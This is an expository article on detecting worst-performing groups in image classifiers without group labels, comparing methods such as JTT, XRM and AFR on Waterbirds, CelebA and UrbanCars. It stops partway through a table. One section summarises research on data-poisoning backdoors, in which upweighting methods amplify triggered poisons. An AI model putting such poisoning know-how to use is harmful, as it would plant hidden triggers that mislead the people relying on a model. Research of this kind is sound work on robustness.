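# Finding the Worst-Performing Groups Without Group Labels When a Model Relies on Several Spurious Correlations

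## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. It learns from labelled examples to use whatever helps predict the label. This can include a *spurious attribute*, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks meant to recognise pneumonia that relied instead on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays. Such a model can be very accurate on average and still fail on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong class. Fixing this is fairly easy when someone has marked those examples, much harder when nobody has, and harder still when the model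 relies on several shortcuts.

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new landscapes. This let them decide how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. In the training images 95% of waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of landbirds have a forest. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, give the exact counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. (More than one version is in use. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has 3,486 and 1,069 for the two large sets, with the same total.)

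A rule that ignores the bird and looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) explains that networks learn features with little variation early in training, and a shortcut does harm when the network learns it before the real features of the class. Once the network can predict most labels from the background, only the 240 images that break the rule are left to train it to use the bird itself. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, the network's accuracy on test images was 93.8% on average but 6.7% on the kind of image it handled worst. After much longer training, it classified every training image correctly but still got only 60.0% on the worst kind of test image, so it had fitted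 the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

### Groups and the two kinds of accuracy

A *group* is the set of examples that share a class $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute, so $g = (y, a)$. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water follow the correlation, so they are *aligned*. The other two groups, which break it, are *conflicting*. Groups are *latent* when $a$ is not recorded. An *inferred group* is a set of examples that a method produces as an estimate of a latent group.

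Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss within that group. The right-hand form is the same quantity sorted by group, and it makes the trouble visible: each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy drops the sizes altogether and takes the lowest accuracy of the model $f_\theta$ on any group in a stated list $\mathcal{G}$:

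$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\right]$$

The per-group results of ordinary training in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), together with the training counts, show how far apart the two measures can be.

| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
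| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

Weighted by these shares, the four accuracies average 97.3%. If the network had misclassified every single waterbird on land, the average would still have been 96.5%. (The weighting matters. In the test set each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so researchers reweight the group accuracies to match the training data. A plain average over the test images would be about 86% for the same model.)

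The conflicting groups have nearly equal accuracy, so which one is worst can be a matter of luck. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the 0.7-point gap between them and landbirds on water amounts to four or five images, well within sampling error. Baseline accuracy also varies between papers. Ordinary training scores 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group in one of the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in the table above and 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues, so a ten-point gain over another paper's baseline may mean very little.

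The other standard dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the photographs, 71,629 show women without blond hair, 66,874 show men without blond hair, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way had 95.6% accuracy on average but 47.2% on blond men.

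### What group labels make possible

With a group label on every training example, one can minimise the loss of the worst group directly. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \hat{R}_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step, it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to them. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence on the updates until their loss falls.

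Much of their paper deals with the problem that a large network can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so the maximum and the average are nearly the same. On CelebA, with standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. The objective starts to matter when something prevents a perfect fit. Under a strong penalty on large network weights, Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training under the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. This would be expected, since a model that cannot fit everything and is trained only to lower the average loss does worse on the small groups first. With fuller tuning, Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, and methods that have less information are now usually compared against these figures.

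A repair that takes less computation changes only part of the network. A neural classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which weights those numbers into a score for each class. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the features fixed and refits only the final layer, which amounts to logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues had evidence that this might be enough. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds got 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The features evidently described the bird well, but the final layer gave the background too much weight. Their *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is the group-balanced form of last-layer retraining. It takes held-out images with group labels, keeps all of the smallest group, draws the same number at random from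 each of the others, and fits a new final layer on the result. They repeat this ten times with different draws and average the layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. *Plain retraining*, which refits the layer without group weights or balancing, has no such safeguard for small groups. Both methods assume that the network has already learned the useful features. In their tests on synthetic images it nearly always had, except when a perfect shortcut was combined with a much harder real feature.

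### Three levels of supervision

Group labels are expensive, and methods differ in where they need them. Group DRO needs them for the whole training set. A second class of methods trains without them but has them for a validation set, a smaller held-out collection that researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. In the strictest case, no group labels are available at all, even for choosing these settings.

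Many methods described as label-free belong to the middle level. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, is the standard case. It trains one model, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. No group label enters the training. But they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, and they tested what happens otherwise:

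| Method | Dataset | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| JTT | CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Learning from Failure | CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

(Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the real one.) All figures are worst-group test accuracy. When JTT is tuned by average accuracy, without validation group labels, it does worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% of ordinary training. That comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary model's settings were tuned with group labels. A fairer baseline might be the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training at standard settings. JTT's results without the labels are very close to these, though the comparison is rough because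 the experiments differ. Still, nearly all of JTT's benefit seems to have depended on the labels that were supposedly only for tuning.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls the labelled tuning examples critical to the performance of such methods, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) notes which well-known methods depend on them. Papers differ, however, in how they classify the methods. DFR goes beyond tuning and fits its final layer on the labelled validation images, yet Garg and colleagues put it in the same class as JTT, while Luo and colleagues put it next to Group DRO. Luo and colleagues also list JTT twice, with and without validation labels, and *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) evaluates its own method in both settings. Reporting both settings seems to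 be the only way to make such results comparable.

A labelled validation set helps a lot on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced its backgrounds. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warn that a validation set split off at random from the training data would be just as skewed and would make tuning noisier. The main obstacle is that somebody must already know to label the background, not the number of labels needed. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth, about 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, and it dropped to 76.0% only at a twentieth. Even so, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, still treat a small labelled validation set as the realistic situation, and their method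 builds on one.

### Several spurious attributes

Both standard datasets have two classes, one binary spurious attribute and four groups. With $m$ binary attributes, a group is a combination $(y, a_1, \dots, a_m)$, so two classes give $2^{m+1}$ groups, which is 8 for two attributes and 64 for five. Sagawa and colleagues tested the five-attribute case on CelebA. They replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO over the 64 groups scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% when it used gender itself. A long and partly wrong list of groups therefore does not necessarily make group DRO fail, as long as the examples have group labels.

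Without group labels, the way a second shortcut changes the group sizes matters more than the number of groups it adds. Suppose that the Waterbirds images also carried a watermark that matched the class 95% of the time, independently of the background. Of the 4,795 training images, about 4,330 would follow both correlations. About 230 would break only the background correlation, another 230 only the watermark correlation, and 12 would break both, about three of them waterbirds. There would no longer be a single minority, because six of the eight groups would break at least one correlation, and some would still follow the other. A waterbird on land with the usual watermark, for example, breaks the background correlation but follows the watermark correlation. Average accuracy is no better a warning of poor worst-group accuracy than it was with one shortcut. On UrbanCars, a dataset with two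 shortcuts, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that ordinary training reaches 98.5% accuracy on data like the training set and 20.0% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups are listed. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so dividing groups further can lower the minimum but never raise it. For example, a group with 80% accuracy might consist of nine tenths at 85% and one tenth at 35%. Any published worst-group accuracy is therefore an upper limit on what a finer division of the same test images would give. But finer divisions soon leave too few examples in some groups to measure accuracy reliably. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% for that group already has a standard error of nearly four points. Dividing them by a second attribute that one in twenty lacked would create a group of nine.

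## How methods find a minority without group labels

A network that relies on a single shortcut gets most examples that conflict with that shortcut wrong, so its mistakes help identify the unlabelled groups. Most methods for the unlabelled case therefore train a first model that probably relies on the shortcut, then use its predictions to make a *two-way split* of the data, or of each class, into one inferred majority and one inferred minority. A second round of training gives the inferred minority more influence.

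### The error set

JTT makes the split most directly, by putting the examples the first model gets wrong into an *error set*. The second model's training data repeat each of these examples a fixed number of times. The first model trains for a limited number of passes through the data, since a perfect fit would leave the error set empty. If training stops too soon, the error set contains almost everything. Liu and colleagues got good results on Waterbirds with 40 to 60 passes, and worse results with fewer or more.

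Two numbers determine how rich such a set is in conflicting examples. Let $r$ be the aligned share of the training data, and suppose that the first model's prediction follows the shortcut except with probability $e$, whatever the group. With two classes, the model gets an aligned example wrong only when it departs from the shortcut, so these errors make up $er$ of the data. It gets a conflicting example wrong whenever it follows the shortcut, which adds $(1-e)(1-r)$. Dividing the second quantity by the sum gives

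$$P(\text{conflicting} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-e)(1-r)}{er + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

This formula comes from Garg and colleagues, who use it to motivate neural classification trees, which repeat such splits. For $r = 0.95$ and $e = 0.02$, it gives $0.049 / 0.068$, or about 72%, although only 5% of the data is conflicting. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that would be about 235 conflicting images and 91 aligned ones.

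The result is quite sensitive to $e$ because there are so many aligned examples that the model can get wrong. Conflicting examples make up half of the errors when $e = 1 - r$, which is 5% here, and about a third when $e$ is 10%. A stronger correlation also lowers their share. With $r = 0.99$ and $e$ still at 2%, only 33% of the errors are conflicting. Conflicting examples are still more common among the errors than in the data as a whole, as long as $e$ is below one half.

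The formula also assumes that the first model departs from the shortcut equally often in every group, and on Waterbirds it doesn't. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group is in JTT's error set than in the training data. Together with the training counts and the share of waterbirds on land that JTT caught, this gives the approximate contents of the set:

| Group | Frequency relative to training data | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of group caught |
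|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 15.92 times | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 6.97 times | 70 | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbird on water | 2.40 times | 139 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 times | 4 | 1% | 0.1% |

Only about 45% of the images in this error set conflict with the correlation, and they make up only half of the 240 conflicting images. More than half of the set is waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. A model that predicts "landbird" too readily will misclassify some waterbirds on any background and correctly classify many landbirds on water.

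These false alarms are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86%. So the error set seems to work through its mix of groups, which also partly corrects the class imbalance, and the choice of individual images hardly matters.

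The class effect is even larger on CelebA. The error set contains 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of the set. By the same calculation as above, about three quarters of the set are blond women.

### Weights instead of a split

A spurious attribute seems to do harm only when it is easier to learn than the class. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning from Failure*, a year before JTT. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training set. A network trained to recognise the digit got 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the network had to recognise the colour instead, with the digit as the shortcut, it got 99.97%.

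The loss curves in the harmful case suggested a way to detect conflicting examples. The loss on aligned examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before falling.

Learning from Failure exploits this difference with its pair of networks. The deliberately biased one minimises a generalised cross-entropy, $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, for example, an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. The network thus concentrates on what it already gets right, which early in training is mostly the aligned examples. The other network trains with an ordinary loss, weighted for each example by

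$$W(x) = \frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x) + L_D(x)}$$

where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased network. If $L_D$ is 0.5, an example with $L_B = 3$ gets a weight of 0.86 and one with $L_B = 0.05$ gets 0.09. There is no threshold and so, strictly speaking, no split. When 99.5% of the coloured digits were aligned, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. On a harder task, where the type of image corruption was the shortcut for the object, it rose from 17.9% to 31.7%.

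Another way around the stopping problem is to use mistakes on data that the first model has never seen. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network to convergence on 80% of the training set and apply it to the other 20%. A network that has memorised its own exceptions still does badly on new ones. In their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), each held-out example gets a weight

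$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is again the probability of the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the size of the class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $p_i = 0.05$ weighs about 52 times as much as one from the same class with $p_i = 0.95$. AFR then refits only the final layer with these weights, under a penalty for moving far from the original layer.

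At that value of $\gamma$, the four Waterbirds groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly even given that the largest group is more than sixty times the size of the smallest. AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with settings tuned on group labels. Compared with ordinary training, AFR took about 6% more computing time and JTT took about three times as long.

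On CelebA it reached only 82.0%, for a reason that affects every method in this family. No value of $\gamma$ gave the groups balanced weights. Qiu and colleagues then trained a separate neural network to find the best possible weighting from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it could not balance the groups either. Refitting the same layer with true group-balanced weights gave 86%. The weighting probably fails because many blond women get the same poor predictions as blond men, and there are far more blond women. JTT's error set has the same problem. A more complex function of the mistakes would probably not help much here, because the mistakes lack the information needed to separate these groups.

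### Environment inference

Other methods are based on invariance across *environments*, which are parts of the data that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. A stable feature, such as the shape of the bird, predicts the class in the same way in every environment, but the background does not. If the environments are unknown, these methods can look for the division of the data across which a first model's features are least stable.

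This is what Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), do. They take a fixed reference model, usually one from ordinary training, with representation $\Phi(x)$. If that representation were invariant, then for every value $h$ it would satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, \text{env}_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, \text{env}_2]$$

EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps so that the data violate the condition as strongly as possible. Suppose the reference model registers only the background, so it does not distinguish between images with water. Putting the waterbirds from these images in the first environment and the landbirds in the second makes the expected class differ as much as possible between the environments. For images with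 land, putting the landbirds in the first environment and the waterbirds in the second has the same effect. The first environment then contains all the aligned images, and the second contains all the conflicting ones. Creager and colleagues prove that this division violates the condition maximally, but note that other divisions do too.

In principle the method of Creager and colleagues allows any number of environments, but all their experiments use two. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the inferred environments reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for Group DRO with true labels. As with JTT, reference models that had not finished training worked better. The method resembled JTT even more closely on a large dataset of online comments, where a faster version of the search put the reference model's errors in one environment and its correct predictions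 in the other.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, point out a weakness in splitting by the errors of an ordinary model. Such a model gets roughly 60% of the worst Waterbirds group right, so a large part of the minority ends up on the majority side. In their experiment, an earlier approach reached 79% when training of the first model stopped at exactly the right time and 68% otherwise. Their own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), tries to make the first model worse in a controlled way:

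1. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data, and records each network's predictions on the half that it does not train on.
2. When such a held-out prediction disagrees with the label, the algorithm may replace the label with the predicted class. With $k$ classes and a predicted probability $p$, it does so with probability $(p - 1/k)\,k/(k-1)$. For two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a prediction at 0.5 never changes a label and one at 0.9 does so 80% of the time.
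3. The network that trains on this example now learns the changed label, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. Over time the labels shift from describing the bird to describing the background.
4. At the end, an example goes into the minority environment if either network's prediction differs from its original label.

This produces two environments, and crossing them with two classes gives four groups. XRM also chooses its settings without group labels, by keeping the pair of networks with the most changed labels. Group DRO on the resulting groups reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human group labels. Across these two datasets and two text datasets, the average was 80.4% with XRM and 80.6% with human labels. JTT without validation group labels averaged 58.9%. On these benchmarks, a two-way split made without group labels can do about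 as well as the true groups.

Mistakes play no direct part in the method of Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*. Their GIC, short for group inference via data comparison, trains a classifier for the spurious attribute itself. It needs a second dataset with a somewhat different mix of groups, and maximises

$$I(y;\, \hat{a}) + \gamma\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a}) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat{a})\big)$$

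where $\hat{a}$ is the inferred attribute. The first term is the mutual information between the attribute and the class in the training data, and it is high for both the background and the bird. The second term measures how far the relation between them changes from one dataset to the other. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds. In the validation set, with its balanced backgrounds, the figure is about 22%. A classifier that followed the bird would show no such change, so the second term favours the background.

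GIC then forms one group for each combination of class and inferred attribute value, which makes four in the standard datasets. The comparison data don't need labels, because Han and Zou derive a version of the second term that uses the image features in place of the class. They report higher precision and recall than earlier inference methods on several datasets. They describe comparison data as easy to obtain, for instance by resampling the training set unevenly. But the attribute's correlation with the class must differ in strength between the training and comparison data, because an attribute whose correlation is equally strong in both adds nothing to the second term.

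### Newer signals

Recent work has looked for first models that separate the groups more cleanly. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, work with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" has a vector too. If the rows of $Z$ are the vectors of the class names, the matrix

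$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes from an image's vector everything that lies along those directions. Zhu and colleagues fit a linear classifier to what remains. With much of the information about the bird gone, this classifier has to rely more on the background. They prove a version of this for linear regression, where the weight on a shortcut grows if the shortcut is positively correlated with the removed information. (Statisticians know this as omitted-variable bias.) They also correct the classifier for unequal class sizes, the problem that filled JTT's error set with waterbirds on water.

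The method splits each class into two inferred groups, the misclassified examples and the correctly classified ones. It then trains another linear classifier to predict all four groups, with a correction for their sizes, and adds the weights of the two groups in each class to get the final classifier.

To check the inferred minority, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the worst group it contains (recall) and what share of it belongs to the worst group (precision). On Waterbirds they found 80.4% recall and 44.3% precision, compared with 78.6% and 24.1% for JTT on the same CLIP features. The worst group has 56 images, so the inferred minority contains 45 of them, and the precision implies that it has about 102 images in total. Higher precision on the worst group does not necessarily mean a better split, because a perfect detector of all 240 conflicting images would have a precision of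 only 23%, with landbirds on water counted as false alarms. The 44.3% precision therefore means either that most landbirds on water went undetected or that the calculation covers only the waterbird class.

The effect on accuracy is clearer. With the smaller of Zhu and colleagues' two main CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.6% without the removal step, 84.3% with it, and 86.8% with true group labels. On CelebA, the figures were 70.0%, 91.1% and 91.5%. Better inference therefore helped a little on Waterbirds and a great deal on CelebA, where mistakes had been such a poor guide for AFR. The method needs class names that CLIP's text encoder represents well, and Zhu and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for these datasets.

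Kumar (*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, 2026) uses a model that has finished training and fits the training data almost perfectly. The idea is that the model has learned one shared rule for the aligned images but memorised the others individually, and that memorised answers are more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image heavily and assigns those whose predicted class changes to the inferred minority of their class, which again makes four groups. The blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

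The test flagged 462 images in total, of which 169 were conflicting. Measured this time over both conflicting groups, recall was 70.4% and precision was 36.6%. Retraining with equal sampling from the four inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. This is a large gain for a procedure that needs only two predictions per image and no stopping point. But the result comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other blur strengths. XRM had also already reached 88.1% on Waterbirds without group labels.

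Memorisation may also not be the explanation. A heavy blur destroys the fine detail of a bird but leaves the broad colours of a forest or a lake. A network that had properly learned to use both the bird and the background might therefore rely on the background when the image is blurred, and change its answer on images where the two conflict. Kumar mentions preliminary evidence that the signal is weaker earlier in training. We would expect this under either explanation, because a network that still misclassifies the conflicting images can't switch from a right answer to a wrong one when they are blurred. Repeating the test with a perturbation that alters the background but not the bird might distinguish the two explanations.

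For a task with two classes and one shortcut, the methods divide the data as follows:

| Method | Signal | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Loss of a biased network relative to a debiased one | A weight for each example |
| JTT | Mistakes of a model stopped early | Two parts |
| AFR | Probability of the correct class on held-out data | A weight for each example |
| EIIL | Violation of invariance | Two environments |
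| XRM | Mistakes of two networks on held-out data | Two environments, or four groups with the class |
| GIC | Change in correlation between two datasets | Two attribute values, or four groups with the class |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Mistakes after removal of class information | Two groups per class |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Predictions that change under blur | Two groups per class |

When there are four groups, the class label provides one of the two splits, and the method infers only the other, which separates two kinds of example. The two weighting methods place examples on a scale, but it also has only one dimension.

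### When a mistake does not mean conflict

Nearly all of these methods rely on two assumptions: that the first model learns the shortcut before the real features, and that its mistakes are mostly conflicting examples. The first assumption can fail without any visible sign in the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with digits whose shape and colour both predict the class, one in 85% of cases and the other in 75%. They varied which of the two features remained reliable at test time:

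| Stronger feature in training | Feature that stays reliable | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape | Colour | 75% | 40% |

Pooling the environments makes the training data indistinguishable between the first two rows, and between the last two. Colour is the easier feature to learn, so XRM always treats it as the shortcut. This helps a lot when colour is the shortcut and does serious damage when it isn't. No method could tell the two situations apart from the pooled training data alone. Creager and colleagues found something similar for EIIL when they varied the label noise. Below 10% noise, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed.

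That failure also shows that a mistake doesn't always indicate a minority example, because a model that has learned the right feature still makes mistakes on mislabelled or unusual images. Learning from Failure draws a parallel with earlier research on randomly labelled examples, which networks also learn late. Pezeshki and colleagues mention a method for handling noisy labels that treats confident mistakes on held-out data as evidence of a wrong label, whereas XRM treats them as evidence of minority membership.

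The enrichment formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of label noise. Take $r = 0.95$ and $e = 0.02$ as before, and suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong at random. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" will almost always enter the error set, because the background contradicts its label. The share of correctly labelled conflicting examples in the set falls from 72% to 63%. With 5% wrong labels it falls to 42%, and mislabelled aligned examples make up another 42%, so extra weight on the error set would teach the second model wrong labels about as strongly as real exceptions. The effect depends on how the noise arises. In the digits of Creager and colleagues, the colour follows the recorded label even when that label is wrong, so wrong labels are equally common among aligned and conflicting examples and aren't concentrated in the error set.

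An attacker can also add examples to the training data to teach the model a harmful behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger pattern appears in an image. This is called a *poisoning attack*. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the training set. On Waterbirds, JTT flagged 98.5% of the poisons, 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, 36.9% of the landbirds on water and 5.0% of the other images. The figure for landbirds on water is close to the 38% in JTT's original error set. On CelebA, JTT flagged 99.9% of the poisons. GEORGE, a method that clusters a model's features, flagged 98.5% of the poisons on Waterbirds.

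The extra weight then helps the attacker. On CelebA the trigger worked on 97.7% of test images after JTT, but on only 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the upweighted set by hand. On Waterbirds the figures were 20.4% and 0.5%. Another of their attacks, which made small changes to images of waterbirds on land and kept the correct labels, is weaker evidence. JTT flagged all of these poisons, but it would have flagged most of the original images too.

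Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a loss threshold cannot separate poisoned examples from legitimate ones. Suppose the first model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.98 in the group where it is most confident. A copy of an image from that group with the wrong label then gets about 0.02 for its label, which is below the average for every legitimate group unless one averages 0.02 or less. The poison will therefore usually have the higher loss. The theorem guarantees this with a given probability only if the model's probabilities vary little within each group. For 90% certainty, by their formula, the standard deviation can be at most about 12% of the gap between the two averages. Real predictions may well vary more than that, so the experiments are more convincing than the proof.

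Defences against poisoning can also mistake minority examples for poisons. Some remove training examples that look like outliers, and these include much of the minority. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested one such defence, EPIc, which drops examples whose gradients are isolated from those of other examples. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the defence as designed and 54.8% when they stopped it from removing minority examples. On Waterbirds, with the trigger attack, the corresponding accuracies were 55.8% and 59.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. They also combined a defence with a group method. A strict defence removed so many minority examples that few remained for the group method to use, while a lenient one left enough poisons for the group method to amplify.

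## Why a two-way split can miss the worst group

Mislabeled and poisoned examples undermine a two-way split by putting the wrong examples in the inferred minority. A second shortcut is a problem even when every example in the minority belongs there, because the minority then contains several groups of very different sizes, and the worst group is usually the smallest.

### The four cells of UrbanCars

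*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this situation. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The background is also either urban or country (such as an alley or a forest road), and so is the other object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of the images of each class, and the object also matches the car in 95%.

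The background and the object are independent within each class, so their shares multiply. In each class, 90.25% of the images follow both correlations, 4.75% break only the background correlation, 4.75% break only the object correlation, and 0.25% break both. With 4,000 training images per class, 10 urban cars and 10 country cars break both.

We can use these shares and the accuracies in *Peel, Don't Whack* to estimate which groups a first model's mistakes would come from. In that paper, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower on images that break only the background correlation, 10.1 points lower on images that break only the object correlation, and 61.4 points lower on images that break both. Accuracy on images that follow both correlations must therefore be about 99.6%.

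| Correlations broken | Images (of 8,000) | Accuracy | Expected mistakes | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7,220 | 99.6% | 26 | 22% |
| Background only | 380 | 90.2% | 37 | 31% |
| Object only | 380 | 88.4% | 44 | 37% |
| Both | 20 | 37.1% | 13 | 10% |

The double-conflict cell has by far the highest error rate, but it is so rare that it accounts for only about a tenth of the errors. That is 42 times its share of the data, yet the two milder cells, with accuracies near 90%, still account for two thirds of the errors.

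This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies test accuracies to training shares. It describes mistakes on new images that have the same mix of groups as the training data, such as the held-out fifth of the data that AFR uses. About four images in that fifth would break both correlations. The result also varies between experiments. With the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for ordinary training, the double-conflict cell accounts for 7% of the mistakes.

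The 37.1% is an average over the two classes. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%, so accuracy for the corresponding group in the other class must have been near 54%. The worst group is probably urban cars on a country background with a farm animal, because the network misclassified 143 of 500 urban cars in the validation set, compared with 76 of 500 country cars. That group has ten training images and would account for about eight of the 120 mistakes.

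### What a perfect split would leave

Suppose a method flags exactly the images that break at least one correlation and gives each a weight of 20, leaving the rest at 1. This would be about right for a single shortcut that matches the class in 95% of images. In every 100 images, the 5 that conflict with the shortcut would have a total weight of 100, and the other 95 would have a total weight of 95. The shortcut would then match the class in 49% of the total weight, making it useless for prediction.

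With two shortcuts the total weight is $90.25 + 20 \times 9.75 = 285.25$. The double-conflict cell gets $5 / 285.25$, or 1.8% of it. Each shortcut still matches the class in $(90.25 + 95) / 285.25$, or 65%, because nearly half of the upweighted images follow the background and nearly half follow the object. Larger weights help, but slowly:

| Weight on the minority | Share of double-conflict cell | Each shortcut matches the class | Shortcuts are right when they agree |
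|---|---|---|---|
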